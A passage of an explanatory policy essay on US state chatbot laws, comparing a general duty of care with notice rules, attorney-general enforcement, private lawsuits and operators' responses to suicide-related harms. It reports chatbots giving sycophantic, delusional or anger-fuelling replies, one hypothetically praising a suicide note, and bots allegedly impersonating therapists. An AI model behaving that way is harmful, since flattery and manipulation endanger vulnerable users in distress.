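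A general duty of care would also answer part of Techdirt's objection, because a court would consider the whole exchange, whereas an operator complies with a notice requirement as soon as the notice appears. A hotline number below a message that praised a suicide note would be a weak defence. Ending the conversation abruptly might also be careless, especially if the operator knew that the person was alone and in danger.

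The general duty in the draft of SB 1119 could have covered harms that nobody had thought to list. The signed version gives companies clearer instructions, and it is easier to train a model on a list of specific acts than on "unreasonable risk".

Critics of a general duty worry about hindsight, because a remark that seemed ambiguous at the time may seem an obvious warning to a jury after a suicide. Even careful counsellors sometimes have clients who die by suicide. A court could guard against hindsight by asking whether the operator had tested for the failure and ignored the results. Companies would still be uncertain about their liability, which large ones can bear more easily than small ones.

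States have mostly avoided choosing between these positions by varying who can sue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), most proposals let attorneys general seek civil penalties, and a significant number let individuals sue. A few laws would make companies liable for particular harms to minors, even if they use a disclaimer. Tennessee proposed making some chatbot conduct a serious felony, which would give operators a strong reason to avoid the subject.

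Enforcement by attorneys general reduces the number of speculative claims, but it depends on staff and budgets. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that some offices lack the staff. Private suits don't depend on those offices' resources. NPR counted at least 75 such suits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Most of the conduct in the best-known cases happened before SB 243 took effect, so operators already faced claims under general law, without any special definition of a companion chatbot.

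Attorneys general have also used that broader law to pressure companies. Bloomberg Government reports that their national association wrote to technology companies in the summer of 2025, promising to protect children from predatory AI products. In December, 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others a letter about sycophantic and delusional replies. According to the Assembly committee, the attorneys general called such replies "dark patterns", a consumer protection term for designs that undermine people's choices. They also expressed concern about chatbots that fuel anger, urge impulsive action or reinforce negative emotions. An attorney general who takes this approach can examine what ChatGPT wrote to someone in distress without first proving that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

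### What operators did under pressure

Some evidence supports each side's prediction. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s after wrongful death lawsuits and investigations into whether its chatbots had impersonated mental health professionals. After states restricted AI therapy in 2025, some apps blocked users in those states, while others changed nothing and waited for the law to become clearer, according to Fortune (2025).

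In the months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI instead added parental controls, trained its models on crisis conversations and published rules against abandoning a suicidal user. The lawsuit may have hastened some of this work, but OpenAI also faced bad publicity and had begun some of the changes earlier. No one can say how much the lawsuit and the publicity each contributed.

The tests from Singapore offer a limited check on Techdirt's forecast. They took place after SB 243 came into force, and the major general-purpose chatbots still held long conversations about suicide, so the law had not caused them to avoid the subject worldwide. But operators can treat Californians differently, and the testers did not set out to measure the law's effect. A better study would send the same messages from California and from a state without a chatbot law, then compare how often users in each state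 saw a crisis notice, received a useful reply or lost access to the conversation.
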